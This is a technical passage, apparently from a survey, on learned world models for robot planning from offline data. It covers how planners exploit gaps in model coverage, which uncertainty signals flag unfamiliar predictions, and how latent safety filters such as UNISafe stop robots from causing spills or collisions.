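Both offline agents usually did worse than the Active agent. In a small maze where a point has to travel from one corner to the opposite one, only the Active agent reached the goal. In ordinary machine learning, the Tandem agent would do about as well as the Active one, because the initial weights rarely matter much.

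Chen and colleagues then counted how often each place along the three agents' paths appeared in the recordings. The median was 650 visits for the Active agent, 54.5 for the Passive agent and 37 for the Tandem agent. All three had learned from the same recordings, but the offline agents went to the places that the recordings covered least. Their world models also made larger errors there. After a bad prediction led to a bad action, the next state was even less familiar, and the agents seldom recovered before the episode ended.

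A better world model doesn't necessarily solve this, because a model can be accurate in the states one policy visits but not in those another policy visits. In one experiment, the team gave the Tandem agent the Active agent's world model at every step of training, so that only the policies differed. Performance hardly suffered in a task with a hopping robot, but it still dropped a lot in one with a four-legged robot.

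Expert data made the problem worse. The Passive agent's scores fell further and its model's errors grew when it trained only on the second half of the Active agent's recordings, made when the Active agent was already skilled. A skilled agent keeps to a few good routes, so its data doesn't cover the places an agent reaches when it strays from them. But offline training wasn't always harmful. In a simplified version of Space Invaders, the Passive agent learned faster than the Active one and needed hardly any new data.

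A small amount of new experience restored most of the lost performance. The team regularly compared the model's error on fresh test episodes with its error on the old recordings. Whenever the ratio exceeded 1.35, the agent collected another 2,000 steps with its current policy. Across the 31 tasks, this added an average of 5.67 percent to the data, and the agents performed about as well as the Active ones. That figure excludes the test episodes, which numbered four for every 5,000 training steps, so the total interaction was higher. In a task with dangerous failures, the new experience may include the accident that the model failed to predict.

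The recordings in this study came from an agent that was learning the task, and by the end they contained many successful runs. Random recordings usually contain few or none, so a policy trained on them has to leave the training data sooner.

Replanning doesn't provide the same correction, because it gives the planner a new image of where the robot is but doesn't change the model. If the robot has walked to cell 39 and the model's training data doesn't include the ledge, the model will still predict open floor in cell 40, however many times the planner replans.

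### Training on the planner's mistakes

If untested errors are the problem, a natural fix seems to be running the planner's choices in a simulator and training the model on what happens. Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025) tried this with DINO-WM in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, with mixed results.

Their planner starts with one random action sequence and calculates how a slight change to each action would affect the predicted distance to the goal. It then adjusts all the actions to reduce that distance, and repeats the process many times. This takes far fewer rollouts than CEM and is more than ten times faster, but it depends on the model's slopes (how much its predictions change when an action changes) as well as the predictions themselves. Ordinary training doesn't directly constrain the slopes. A neural network can respond strongly to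 tiny action changes that would make no difference in the real world, and a planner that follows the slopes will find them.

The team compared two kinds of extra training. In online training, the planner makes a plan, a simulator carries it out, and the real result goes into the training data. Adversarial training needs no simulator. For each recorded step, the method shifts the action and the image code slightly in the direction that increases the model's error the most, then trains the model to predict the original next image code. This makes the model's predictions change more smoothly as the actions change.

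| Task | Original model | After online training | After adversarial training | CEM with the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Roll a ball through a maze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Go through a door in a wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |

With the gradient-based planner, online training helped only in the maze and didn't shrink the gap between the model's predictions and the simulator. Parthasarathy and colleagues conclude that missing coverage isn't necessarily the cause of that gap, and that more data alone won't make this kind of planner reliable. Adversarial training shrank the gap, and success rose in all three tasks.

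This is hard to reconcile with the results of Chen and colleagues, whose agents recovered after a little new data. The planners may be the reason. A gradient-based planner can adjust every action by any amount, so after training fixes one error, the planner can probably still reach many others. The results with CEM, which only samples, are inconclusive. Online training raised its success rate by at most 8 percentage points in the maze and on the wall task, and made no difference to block pushing.

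Adversarial training may have a drawback for safety because it teaches the model that a slightly different action leads to the same next state. This is true for most movements but false at a tipping point. If the arm is holding the mug at 44 degrees and water spills at 45, tilting it one more degree causes a spill, which a smoother model may not predict. The team found that shifts that are too large can reduce performance, but their tests measured how often the planner reached its goal, so they don't show how well the smoother model predicts accidents.

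### When the model isn't to blame

Some planning failures have little to do with the model's errors. A planner also needs a score that ranks good plans above bad ones and a search that finds the good ones. A fault in either can be mistaken for a fault in the model.

One such fault concerns when the score is applied. With replanning, the robot carries out only the first few of the H steps in each plan. If the score depends only on the predicted state at step H, a plan in which the robot waits and then rushes to the goal scores as well as one in which it sets off immediately. The robot carries out the waiting part, plans again, and may get the same kind of plan each time. Vesessook and Yang tested this with models like LeWorldModel in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Without changing the learned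 models, they repaired planning in block pushing and in a world with two rooms by scoring the predicted state at the end of the part the robot will carry out. Adding up the score over all the steps largely repaired planning in a broader set of tasks, also with the models unchanged.

Better timing was not enough when the route to the goal first led away from it. In a version of the two-room world with a distant door, the planner succeeded 26.5 percent of the time with the best single score. When it instead received intermediate targets and a local controller to reach each one, it succeeded 78.8 to 92.7 percent of the time. Retrieving the most similar recorded route also worked well, so the intermediate targets may matter more than the model.

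*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a reproduction of LeWorldModel in the two-room world. The planner reached 94 percent of goals 25 steps away but only 26 percent of those 100 steps away. The paper attributes the failures to the planning objective and finds that the model already contained what the planner needed. Compounding error could also explain the drop, and the simulation lemma allows for it, but of three versions of the model, the one with the least accurate one-step predictions was the best at reaching distant goals.

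The search can also cause the failure. Jia and colleagues checked for this by having the model score a plan they knew would work. If that plan scores better than every plan the search tried, the search missed it. If one of the failed plans scores better, the model's predictions caused the failure.

| Task, with DINO-WM | Failures where the search missed a better-scored solution | Full successes: normal search | Full successes: four times larger search |
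|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block | 29 of 34 | 62 of 96 | 70 of 96 |
| Metaworld robot-arm tasks | 0 of 67 | 45 of 112 | 43 of 112 |

More searching helped in block pushing because the model predicted the solution correctly, but the search hadn't found it. More searching didn't help in Metaworld because the planner had already found plans that the model incorrectly scored above better ones.

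The same task can switch from one kind of failure to the other when the model gets worse. Jia and colleagues left the block-pushing task unchanged but stored the numbers in the model's predictor less precisely. In a set of development tasks, bad predictions accounted for 22 percent of the failures at full precision, 80 percent with six bits per number, and 91 percent with four bits. On 96 new episodes, a planner that started its search from demonstrations succeeded 86 times with the full model, 57 times with the six-bit model, and 6 times with the four-bit model. Averaging the demonstrations without any model succeeded 53 times.

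## Can the model tell when it is outside its data?

A world model returns a prediction for any state and action, even unfamiliar ones, and the prediction doesn't show how much data supports it. Engineers therefore calculate an uncertainty signal, a separate number that should be high where data is missing. A planner can use this signal to avoid plans that depend on unsupported predictions.

Uncertainty due to missing data is called epistemic, and more data would remove it. Uncertainty due to chance remains no matter how much data there is. If a bumped mug falls one time in ten for reasons the camera can't show, a million recorded bumps will establish the 10 percent rate but won't reveal whether the next bump will make the mug fall.

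### Disagreement between models

The most common signal comes from an ensemble, a set of models trained on the same recordings from different random starting weights. Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, train K small networks to predict the code of the next image. For each state and action, they calculate the variance of the K predictions f₁ to f_K around their average f̄:

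u(s, a) = 1/(K − 1) × Σₖ ‖fₖ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

A planner can calculate how much the predictions of an ensemble's networks differ before the robot moves, because the calculation needs only the model. Training pushes every network towards the recorded outcomes, so their predictions are similar where there is plenty of data. Elsewhere, the predictions depend more on each network's starting weights and often differ.

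For example, suppose a linear system follows the rule xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ, and five models have learned the weights 0.898, 0.899, 0.900, 0.901 and 0.902 from noisy recordings. At x = 1, the sample variance of their predictions, u, is 0.0000025. At x = 1,000, u is 2.5, a million times as large, and the predictions are also less accurate.

Ensembles also handle random outcomes well. Five networks, each trained on thousands of bumped mugs, will all predict the same average lean of nine degrees. Their disagreement is close to zero, as it should be, because more data wouldn't change the prediction.

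But all the models in an ensemble can make the same wrong prediction. Suppose the linear system has a spring bumper at x = 20 and the recordings stop well short of it. None of the five models includes a bumper, so at x = 21 their predictions differ by less than 0.1, and all five are wrong. Disagreement measures how much a prediction depends on the random choices made in training, which may matter much less than what is missing from the recordings. Neural networks vary more than these five models, but the members of an ensemble usually share a design, a training method and the same gaps in their data.

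### Novelty scores

A novelty score measures how unlike the training data a state is. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, can provide this score. After training on the recordings, it rebuilds familiar states more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so its rebuilding error can serve as the score. A density model instead estimates how common similar states are in the data. Both methods can score the current camera image or a predicted state in a rollout, so the score is also available before the robot acts.

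A novelty score computed from codes instead of images can reflect only the differences that the encoder preserves. If the encoder gives a ledge the same code as open floor, both get the same novelty score.

Another problem with scoring predicted states is that a wrong prediction can look familiar, as when the model of Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy moved a car out of danger. The problem is even worse in the corridor with a ledge at cell 40, where the novelty check would flag a correct prediction of a drop because the recordings contain nothing like it, but accept a wrong prediction of more floor because it looks familiar.

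### Surprise

Surprise measures how far the real outcome differs from the prediction, so it is available only after the robot has acted. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, use a measure that DreamerV3 already calculates in training:

surprise = KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)]

Here p is the model's distribution over the next code z given the history h, and q is the distribution given both h and the new image x. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

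Surprise, unlike the other two signals, uses new evidence from where the robot is. The models in an ensemble might all predict that the floor continues at cell 40, but the first image from the fall would contradict them. By then the robot has fallen, so surprise is more useful when errors build up slowly, such as when a wheel starts to slip.

Surprise can also be high because an outcome is random, even when the model has learned its true probability. If a perfect model gives a spill its true chance of one in 10,000, its surprise, measured by log loss, is 9.2 nats when the spill happens. A television in the background that shows one of 1,000 images at random adds an average of 6.9 nats per frame, however long the model trains. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, and Liu and colleagues give it as a reason to prefer disagreement for guiding exploration.

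Faulty sensors produce surprise too. Zollicoffer and colleagues found that surprise rose as they added more noise to sensor data in two simulators, one for city driving and one for robot safety. Their agent ignores sensors that cause high surprise, which kept its performance up when some sensors failed. With only one camera, the agent rejects an image that its autoencoder rebuilds badly and relies on the world model's prediction instead. This makes sense when the camera is broken, but an unfamiliar accident could also produce such an image, and the agent would then replace a true image with a wrong prediction.

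### Subtracting a penalty

A planner can use an uncertainty signal to be pessimistic, which means treating poorly covered predictions as bad outcomes. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, do this by changing the reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

The number λ sets the size of the penalty. A policy then trains on rollouts in the model with the reduced reward.

The guarantee assumes that u(s, a) is at least as large as the model's error for every state and action. As in the simulation lemma, the error can be measured as the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. With rewards between 0 and 1, an error of e on one step can change the value of what follows by at most γe/(1 − γ). If λ = γ/(1 − γ), the penalty on each step is at least as large as this possible change. A policy's penalised value in the model therefore can't be higher than its true value.

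Suppose the mug tips with probability 0.001 per step, but the model predicts that it never tips. With γ = 0.99, λ is 99. If u is exactly 0.001, the penalty is 0.099 per step and the penalised value is (1 − 0.099) × 100 = 90.1, just below the true value of 91.0. If u is wrongly zero, the penalised value is 100 and the guarantee fails. If u is ten times too large, the penalised value is 1, so a good plan scores the same as knocking the mug over on the first step.

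Yu and colleagues also prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as any other policy π, minus 2λ times the model's total uncertainty when π is run in it. That uncertainty should be small for the policy that made the recordings, so the new policy should do about as well as that one, which is a low standard when the recordings come from random actions.

In practice, nobody has a signal that is sure to exceed the error everywhere, and Yu and colleagues say theirs isn't guaranteed to. They train an ensemble in which each member predicts a mean and a spread for the next state, and they use the largest predicted spread as u. For the bumped mug, this spread is about 27 degrees even after a million examples, so the penalty also applies to randomness the model has already learned. In unfamiliar places, the predicted spread is also a guess.

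*Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes how later researchers tried other penalties in the same framework. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several of these penalties with the model's true error along a rollout of a simulated hopping robot, and the variance across the ensemble matched the error most closely. The penalties it compared followed the model's error more closely than they followed distance from the training data.

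### Stopping at the edge of the data

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead classifies a state-action pair as known if the model's error there is guaranteed to be at most α, and as unknown otherwise. In the version of the model used for planning, any unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which has a large negative reward and no way out. A plan that reaches an unknown pair therefore loses any reward it could have earned afterwards.

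As with MOPO, a policy's value in this pessimistic model can't be much higher than its true value. The price is that the planner may miss the best policy. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the best policy first reaches an unknown pair after T steps, the loss from avoiding unknown pairs is at most

2γᵀ/(1 − γ)

plus terms that shrink with more data. In the corridor, 10,000 random episodes typically reach about cell 28. For a plan that goes straight to something useful at cell 40, T is about 28 and the bound is 151 out of a possible 200, so the planner may lose most of the value. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no offline method can do much better.

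The working version replaces the guaranteed error bound with a comparison of four networks' predictions. A state-action pair counts as unknown if any two predictions differ by more than a threshold, which the engineer has to tune. Like MOPO, this version loses its guarantee if the networks' predictions are wrong but close together.

Yu and colleagues suggest that a gradual penalty may be useful because it lets the policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. That helps a robot reach a distant goal. A gradual penalty is less suitable when one of those actions could cause an accident, since a large enough reward outweighs the penalty.

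### Early results on random data

Both teams used D4RL, a benchmark of recordings from simulated robots. Each of its random datasets contains a million steps from a policy network with random weights. The scores run from about 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. MOPO extends MBPO, which lacks the penalty.

| Simulated robot | MBPO | MOPO | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 30.7 | 35.4 | 25.6 |
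| Hopper | 4.5 | 11.7 | 53.6 |
| Walker2d | 8.6 | 13.6 | 37.3 |

MOPO's penalty added between 5 and 7 points to MBPO's scores. MOReL did much better on two of the robots, but it also trains its policy differently, so the HALT state may not be the reason. All the scores are far below the expert's.

Better data made a large difference. Kidambi and colleagues compared policies learned from random recordings with policies learned from an equal amount of data collected by a partly trained policy. On four simulated robots, the policies learned from random data earned 27 to 65 percent as much reward as the others. Pessimism can keep a policy away from situations the data doesn't cover, but it can't make up for the missing data.

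Newer methods have replaced both systems, mostly by changing how they measure uncertainty, but the two ways of using that measurement remain. Bista still presents them as the standard forms of pessimism in 2026, and *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that its own cut-off rule amounts to planning with a HALT state.

Engineers can also discard whole rollouts. Liu and colleagues flag a predicted state when its disagreement is well above the moving average for that step of the rollout, and they drop rollouts with too many flags. Their agent learns online and also gets a bonus for exploring uncertain states. After 100,000 training steps in a motorway simulation, it drove 502 metres on average, compared with 391 for plain DreamerV3. Its crash intensity was also higher, at 3,064 compared with 2,449, but was about the same per metre.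 In offline training, a threshold based on a moving average would be a weak safeguard, because the average rises if every rollout leaves the data.

### Disagreement on a walking robot

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) applies MOPO's penalty to a four-legged robot and a humanoid. In its world model, RWM-U, one network summarises the last 32 time steps, and five small output networks each predict the next observation. The variance between the five predictions is u. A policy then trains on 100-step rollouts, with λu subtracted from the reward.

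On recordings from the four-legged robot, the five output networks disagreed more as the rollout went on, and the real error rose too. But all five receive the same summary, so they will probably agree if that summary makes a new situation look like an old one.

Performance depended heavily on the size of the penalty, λ. When λ was 0.5 or less, policies earned high rewards in the model, but outside it the robot collided with things or failed to walk. When λ was 2 or more, the robot stood still or barely moved. A value of 1 worked well, but finding it required tests outside the model, just as Ha and Schmidhuber had to play the real game to choose a temperature.

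The team also varied how much of the training data came from the physical robot. The policy that collected the data scored 0.79.

| Simulated steps | Real steps | Score on the physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 |

Some real data helped, but adding more made the policy worse and increased the failure rate. Li and colleagues attribute this to the lack of risky behaviour, including failures, in the real recordings. The uncertainty penalty didn't make up for this gap.

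This data came from policies at various stages of training, under heavily varied simulated conditions, and from a trained policy on the real robot, not from random actions. Li and colleagues did train on random data in simulation, where every method they tested performed better as data quality improved.

Error and disagreement both tend to grow along a rollout, so they could be correlated simply because both increase with the number of steps. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) checked this independently, using the released RWM-U model and 20 trajectories. The correlation was still at least 0.58 among predictions the same number of steps ahead, so disagreement does help identify the rollouts that go wrong. But the evidence is limited, and a repeat on newly trained models had only four independent trajectories.

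A correct ranking is enough to choose the more reliable of two rollouts, but MOPO also needs the size of the uncertainty estimate u to be right, because that size determines how much reward a plan loses.

Ranking predictions by disagreement can also fail away from the training data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) used five versions of a model that differed only in their random seeds. The correlation between their disagreement and their error was 0.68 when the test behaviour came from a policy for the task, but 0.03 when it was random. The correlation weakened as either the starting situation or the later actions moved away from the training data. A model trained on random actions would face the opposite change, from random behaviour to purposeful plans, and the correlation could well weaken there too.

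In the same experiments, predicted codes moved towards the training data and away from what actually happened. A novelty check on those codes could therefore miss the same errors that disagreement misses. Still, combining disagreement with a measure of closeness to the data ranked errors better than disagreement alone.

### A novelty check in the planner

Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, tested a novelty score on models trained entirely on random actions. They added an autoencoder to DINO-WM and trained it on the same images as the world model. CEM then searched for the plan with the lowest total cost:

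L = L_goal + w × Σᵢ Lᵢ

L_goal is the distance between the last predicted code and the goal, and Lᵢ is the autoencoder's reconstruction error for the i-th predicted code. The weight w sets how strongly the planner avoids unfamiliar predictions.

The three simulated tasks were pushing small particles, pushing a rope, and picking up and placing a cloth. The team deliberately used little data: 100 random trajectories for the particles, 1,000 for the rope and 100 for the cloth. The table gives the final Chamfer distance from the goal, where lower is better.

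| Task | No novelty check (w = 0) | w = 0.125 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.375 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

The headline results use the best weight for each task, which reduces the distance by 7 percent for the particles, 27 percent for the rope and 42 percent for the cloth. Choosing the best of several weights after seeing the results tends to exaggerate the gain, just as a planner's best-looking plan is usually overrated. But a single weight of 0.25 also improved all three tasks. The size of the benefit is uncertain because each figure averages only five scenes, without error bars, and the cloth results jump up and down as the weight rises.

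Without the check, DINO-WM scored 1.394 on the rope, much worse than the 0.41 that Zhou and colleagues reported, so the check may help a better-trained model less. The tests measured how close the planner came to its goal, so they don't show whether the check would prevent accidents. Jing and Boularias acknowledge that their method is biased against unseen states, including harmless ones.

### Detecting impossible predictions

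A novelty check normally looks at each state by itself, so it can miss an impossible change between two ordinary states. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) instead checks whether the predicted state could follow from the current one. It calls a prediction hallucinated if it has a negligible chance of occurring. It distinguishes predicted states that no action could lead to, as when an object jumps across the room, from those that some action could lead to, but not the one the robot took.

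The method works as follows:

1. Take the codes of two successive images from a recording.
2. Add random noise to the second code.
3. Train a network to estimate the direction back towards the real code, given the noisy code and the first code.
4. Give the trained network a prediction from the world model. The longer the correction it outputs, the more suspicious the prediction.

Nobody has to label predictions as right or wrong for this training. The code has a separate part for each of 196 image patches, so the sizes of the corrections also show where the error probably is.

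Alrasheed and colleagues tested MEND on DINO-WM in two navigation tasks, training the detector on about 500 trajectories. The first row shows how often a randomly chosen wrong prediction scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. The last row gives the average precision for finding the wrong patches. Guessing would give 0.50 in every row.

| | Door in a wall | Maze |
|---|---|---|
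| Finding wrong predictions, MEND | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Finding wrong predictions, simple density model | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Finding the wrong patches, MEND | 0.71 | 0.87 |

For this test, the team counted a prediction as wrong if its error was above the median, so half of all predictions counted as wrong by definition. The scores measure how well MEND separates larger errors from smaller ones, which isn't quite the same as separating impossible predictions from possible ones.

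The network's output can also help correct a prediction. One correction reduced the average error by 6.4 percent in the wall task and 3.0 percent in the maze, and it improved nearly every prediction. The remaining error mostly shifts the prediction to another plausible state, and the method cannot detect that this state is wrong.

This limit matters a great deal for accidents. Suppose the arm loosens its grip on the mug and the model predicts that the mug stays in the gripper. The mug would have stayed there if the grip were firm, so the predicted state is reachable and the check doesn't flag it. Many of the false successes that Xu and colleagues found in robot world models are probably of this kind. Giving MEND the action as an extra input left its score at 0.80. A separate check, which inferred the action from the predicted change and compared it with the real action, scored 0.49. The world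 model's predictions fit the action even when they are wrong.

### Low scores after random training

Suppose an ensemble has trained on 10,000 random episodes from the corridor, which has a ledge at cell 40. The networks agree at cell 5 because they have all trained on many thousands of visits there. The recordings don't include cell 35, but the networks may still agree there because each extends the rule for open floor, and their prediction is correct. They may agree about the step from cell 39 to cell 40 for the same reason, and the disagreement score can be as low as at the other two cells, but this prediction is wrong and the robot falls.

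No formula can separate the last two cases using the recordings alone, because a corridor with continuous floor at cell 40 could have produced the same recordings. Suppose the model assigns probability p to a drop at cell 40. Its error is 1 − p if there is a ledge and p if there isn't. MOPO's guarantee requires u to be at least as large as the error in either case, so u must be at least one half. With λ = 99, the penalty for a single step is then at least 49.5, while the best possible plan is worth 100. An ensemble whose members agree would give a penalty close to zero.

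To meet this requirement, a signal would have to be high wherever the recordings do not rule out a serious danger. After training on random actions, that may include most of the states a useful plan has to pass through. The robot would then hardly move, as with the largest penalties in RWM-U. Ordinary disagreement can have a similar effect. In *When World Models Lie* (2026), a safety filter that treated unfamiliar states as unsafe gave a robot arm the lowest failure rate of the methods compared, but the arm often stalled before finishing its task.

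Low disagreement scores are most reliable in places that random behaviour visits often, because engineers can check against held-out recordings that low disagreement goes with small errors there. Even in those places, a low score doesn't mean that the predicted risk of a rare accident is right. All the networks train on the same average loss, so if training stops early, they may all greatly underestimate the risk. Their predictions would then differ very little, and the planner would treat the movement as both safe and well understood.

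## How should a safety decision use a model with gaps?

A robot can check each action for safety before carrying it out, but a check that relies on the world model has the same gaps as the planner. An engineer has to decide what the robot should do when the prediction for an action is based on too little data. Allowing every such action risks an accident, and blocking them all may leave the robot unable to do its job.

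Engineers call the component that makes this check a safety filter. When a proposed action may lead to failure, the filter replaces it with a fallback action, such as braking or backing away. The planner or policy that proposed the action can stay as it is.

### Latent safety filters

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a filter that works on a world model's codes. The filter suits failures that are easy to see in an image but hard to describe with a formula, such as sweets spilling out of a bag.

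The filter starts with a failure classifier, ℓ(z), which gives each code z a margin that is positive if the state is safe and negative if the failure has already happened. People label recorded images as safe or failed, and a small network learns the margin from those labels.

A spill is often unavoidable before any sweets leave the bag, so the filter also needs a value V(z). This is the lowest margin the robot will have from now on if it always takes the best evasive action. It satisfies

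V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(f(z, a)) }

where f is the world model. The maximum picks the action that leads to the safest next state, and the minimum makes sure that a later success can't cancel an earlier failure. If V is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does.

For example, suppose the corridor robot is sliding right at 3 cells per step, and braking cuts its speed by 1 before each move. If it brakes from cell 36, it slides to cell 38, then to cell 39, and stops. If it brakes from cell 37, it slides to cell 39, then to cell 40, where it falls off the ledge. Let ℓ be +1 on the floor and −1 after a fall. At cell 37 and this speed, ℓ is still +1, but V is already −1.

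Before each step, the filter uses the world model to predict the next code under the proposed action. If V of that code is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise it carries out the fallback, which is the action with the highest predicted V. There are too many codes to calculate V exactly, so a second network learns V from rollouts in the world model.

In a simulated test, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking the red ones over. In one recorded accident, V turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier did not detect a failure until step 28, when they were down. Across 50 attempts, the filter reduced the failure rate from 36 to 20 percent and raised the success rate from 64 to 80 percent.

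### Tests with random data

Two of the team's experiments used mostly or only random recordings. In the first, a simulated car drives at a constant speed around an arena 2 metres wide and must avoid a round obstacle in the middle. The team trained the world model on 2,000 episodes of random steering. The car's motion is simple enough that the team could calculate V exactly and check the learned filter against it. The filter wrongly rated 0.3 percent of states as safe and 2.1 percent as unsafe. From 250 starting states where escape was possible, its fallback avoided the obstacle 240 times. A filter that learned from the car's true position instead of images avoided it 246 times.

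Random data suited this task unusually well. The car can't stop or reverse, so it crosses the arena even when steered at random. The obstacle covers about a fifth of the floor, and a collision doesn't end the episode, so the recordings probably contain plenty of failures.

The second experiment used a physical arm and an open bag of Skittles. Of the 1,300 training trajectories, 1,000 came from random actions. In another 150, a person picked up the bag without spilling, and in the last 150 the person spilled sweets on the table. The team then tested the filter on a policy trained on demonstrations with a secretly sealed bag, from which it had learned to lift the bag by its closed end. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet. A second policy, which already lifted the bag safely, did equally well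 with and without the filter.

It is hard to attribute this result to the random data because the training data also included 150 deliberate spills. Nakamura and colleagues point out that the filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict, so training needs some unsafe examples.

The filter still worked on Skittles bags of a different colour, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer and more papery. The team suspects that the image encoder represented the new bags as similar to the original ones, but the predictor's training data didn't show how they move.

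### How a gap gets past the filter

V depends on the best evasive action, so the filter, like the planner, tends to favour actions whose outcomes the model overrates. If the model wrongly predicts that even one evasive action will work, V is positive and the filter lets the robot continue. When the robot then needs the fallback, the filter may choose that same action.

In Seo and colleagues' car simulation, for example, the model's prediction moved the car out of a danger area that was absent from the recordings. The classifier correctly judges the predicted state to be safe, so V stays positive and the filter passes the action.

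Gaps can also make a filter too restrictive. Nakamura and colleagues trained another world model on recordings in which the car only went straight or turned left. The resulting filter rated states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right, because the recordings never showed that escape. The other filter was too permissive because its model was missing data about dangers.

### Counting unfamiliar predictions as failures

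Seo and colleagues' repair, called UNISafe, adds an uncertainty signal to the margin. A small ensemble predicts the next code, and the signal u compares the spread of the members' combined prediction with the average spread of their separate ones. It is high when the members predict different things, and low when they all predict the same random outcome. The new margin is

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where ε is a threshold and κ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if the classifier sees a failure or if u exceeds ε. The rest of the filter works as before, so V now also turns negative when the robot can no longer avoid unfamiliar territory.

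The signal depends on the current code and the action, because the predicted code can look normal even when the prediction is wrong. In a test on a car whose recordings never entered the forbidden area, UNISafe detected 95 percent of the unsafe states, compared with 56 percent for a filter based only on how common the predicted code was.

To set ε, the team used trajectories held back from training, 500 of them for the car. For each trajectory, the method finds the level that 95 percent of the steps stay below, then sets ε to the 476th smallest of the 500 levels. If a new trajectory comes from the same source, there is at least a 95 percent chance that at least 95 percent of its steps will stay below ε. This limits false alarms on familiar data, but it doesn't limit how often the method misses an unfamiliar and dangerous step, because the team had no such steps to calibrate on. The choice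 of ε matters a great deal, since raising it by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states recognised from 95 to 43 percent.

UNISafe helps most when the recordings contain few failures. With 1,000 expert trajectories that avoided the obstacle, the older filter had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe states) of 50 percent, no better than guessing, while UNISafe had 84 percent. Adding 500 random trajectories, many of which hit the obstacle, raised both filters to 97 percent.

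In the next, harder test, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table shows the results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Older latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
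| UNISafe with plain ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate but overrode more than a third of the actions. The filter in the last row uses a cruder signal that partly mixes chance with missing data. It prevented slightly more failures than UNISafe, but the arm completed fewer tasks than it did with no filter.

On a physical arm playing Jenga, the team replayed 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down. The tower still fell in 82 percent of the replays with the older filter and in 8 percent with UNISafe. The training data for this task were 480 successful extractions, 90 failures and 150 random trajectories in which the arm touched nothing. If the data had included only the random trajectories, every contact with a block would have been unfamiliar, and UNISafe would probably have kept the arm away from the tower.

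### Widening the margin after an error

UNISafe depends on disagreement between the models in its ensemble, so it has no protection when they all make the same error. *When World Models Lie* demonstrates this with a car that drove into a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The ensemble's disagreement hardly changed there, and the car hit an obstacle.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) adjusts the filter's switching threshold while the robot is running, but it also failed in the same test. Its signal compares the value network's estimate with an updated estimate from the same network. Both estimates depend on the same wrong world model, so they matched, and the signal stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone.

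The filter that *When World Models Lie* proposes uses evidence from outside the model. After each step, it measures the distance between the code that the model predicted and the code of the image that actually arrived. It then works as follows:

1. Store the new error with the earlier ones.
2. Choose a radius that should cover most errors, based on those seen so far.
3. Search all codes within this radius of the next predicted code for the one with the lowest V.
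4. Use this lowest value, instead of V at the prediction itself, to decide whether the robot may carry out the action.

Large prediction errors widen the radius, which makes the filter more cautious, and accurate predictions let it shrink again. With the paper's settings, the target is for the error to exceed the radius on one step in five. Each step where this happens lowers an internal level by 0.04, and every other step raises it by 0.01. A lower level means a wider radius. At the start, when no errors have been recorded, the filter uses the largest radius allowed.

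In the slippery zone, the errors rose at once and the fallback steered the car away in time. The team also tested the filter on a physical arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, the filter rescued at least twice as many bad throws as any of the other filters.

Like any measure of surprise, this approach can add caution only after a prediction error that the robot survives. In the corridor with a ledge at cell 40, the 39 correct predictions before the fall also narrow the radius, so the filter is least restrictive when the robot steps off the edge.

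The paper's coverage theorem has the same limit, because it concerns the share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius. For the settings used in the paper's simulated arm task, with T steps, the theorem puts this share at no more than

0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T

for at least 95 percent of trajectories. Over 100 steps, the bound is 47 percent. A fall takes only one step, so a robot that falls on step 40 of such a run is well within it. The paper describes the method as reactive and without formal safety guarantees. It also notes that the theorem can fail because the filter's own recovery actions may be missing from the calibration data.

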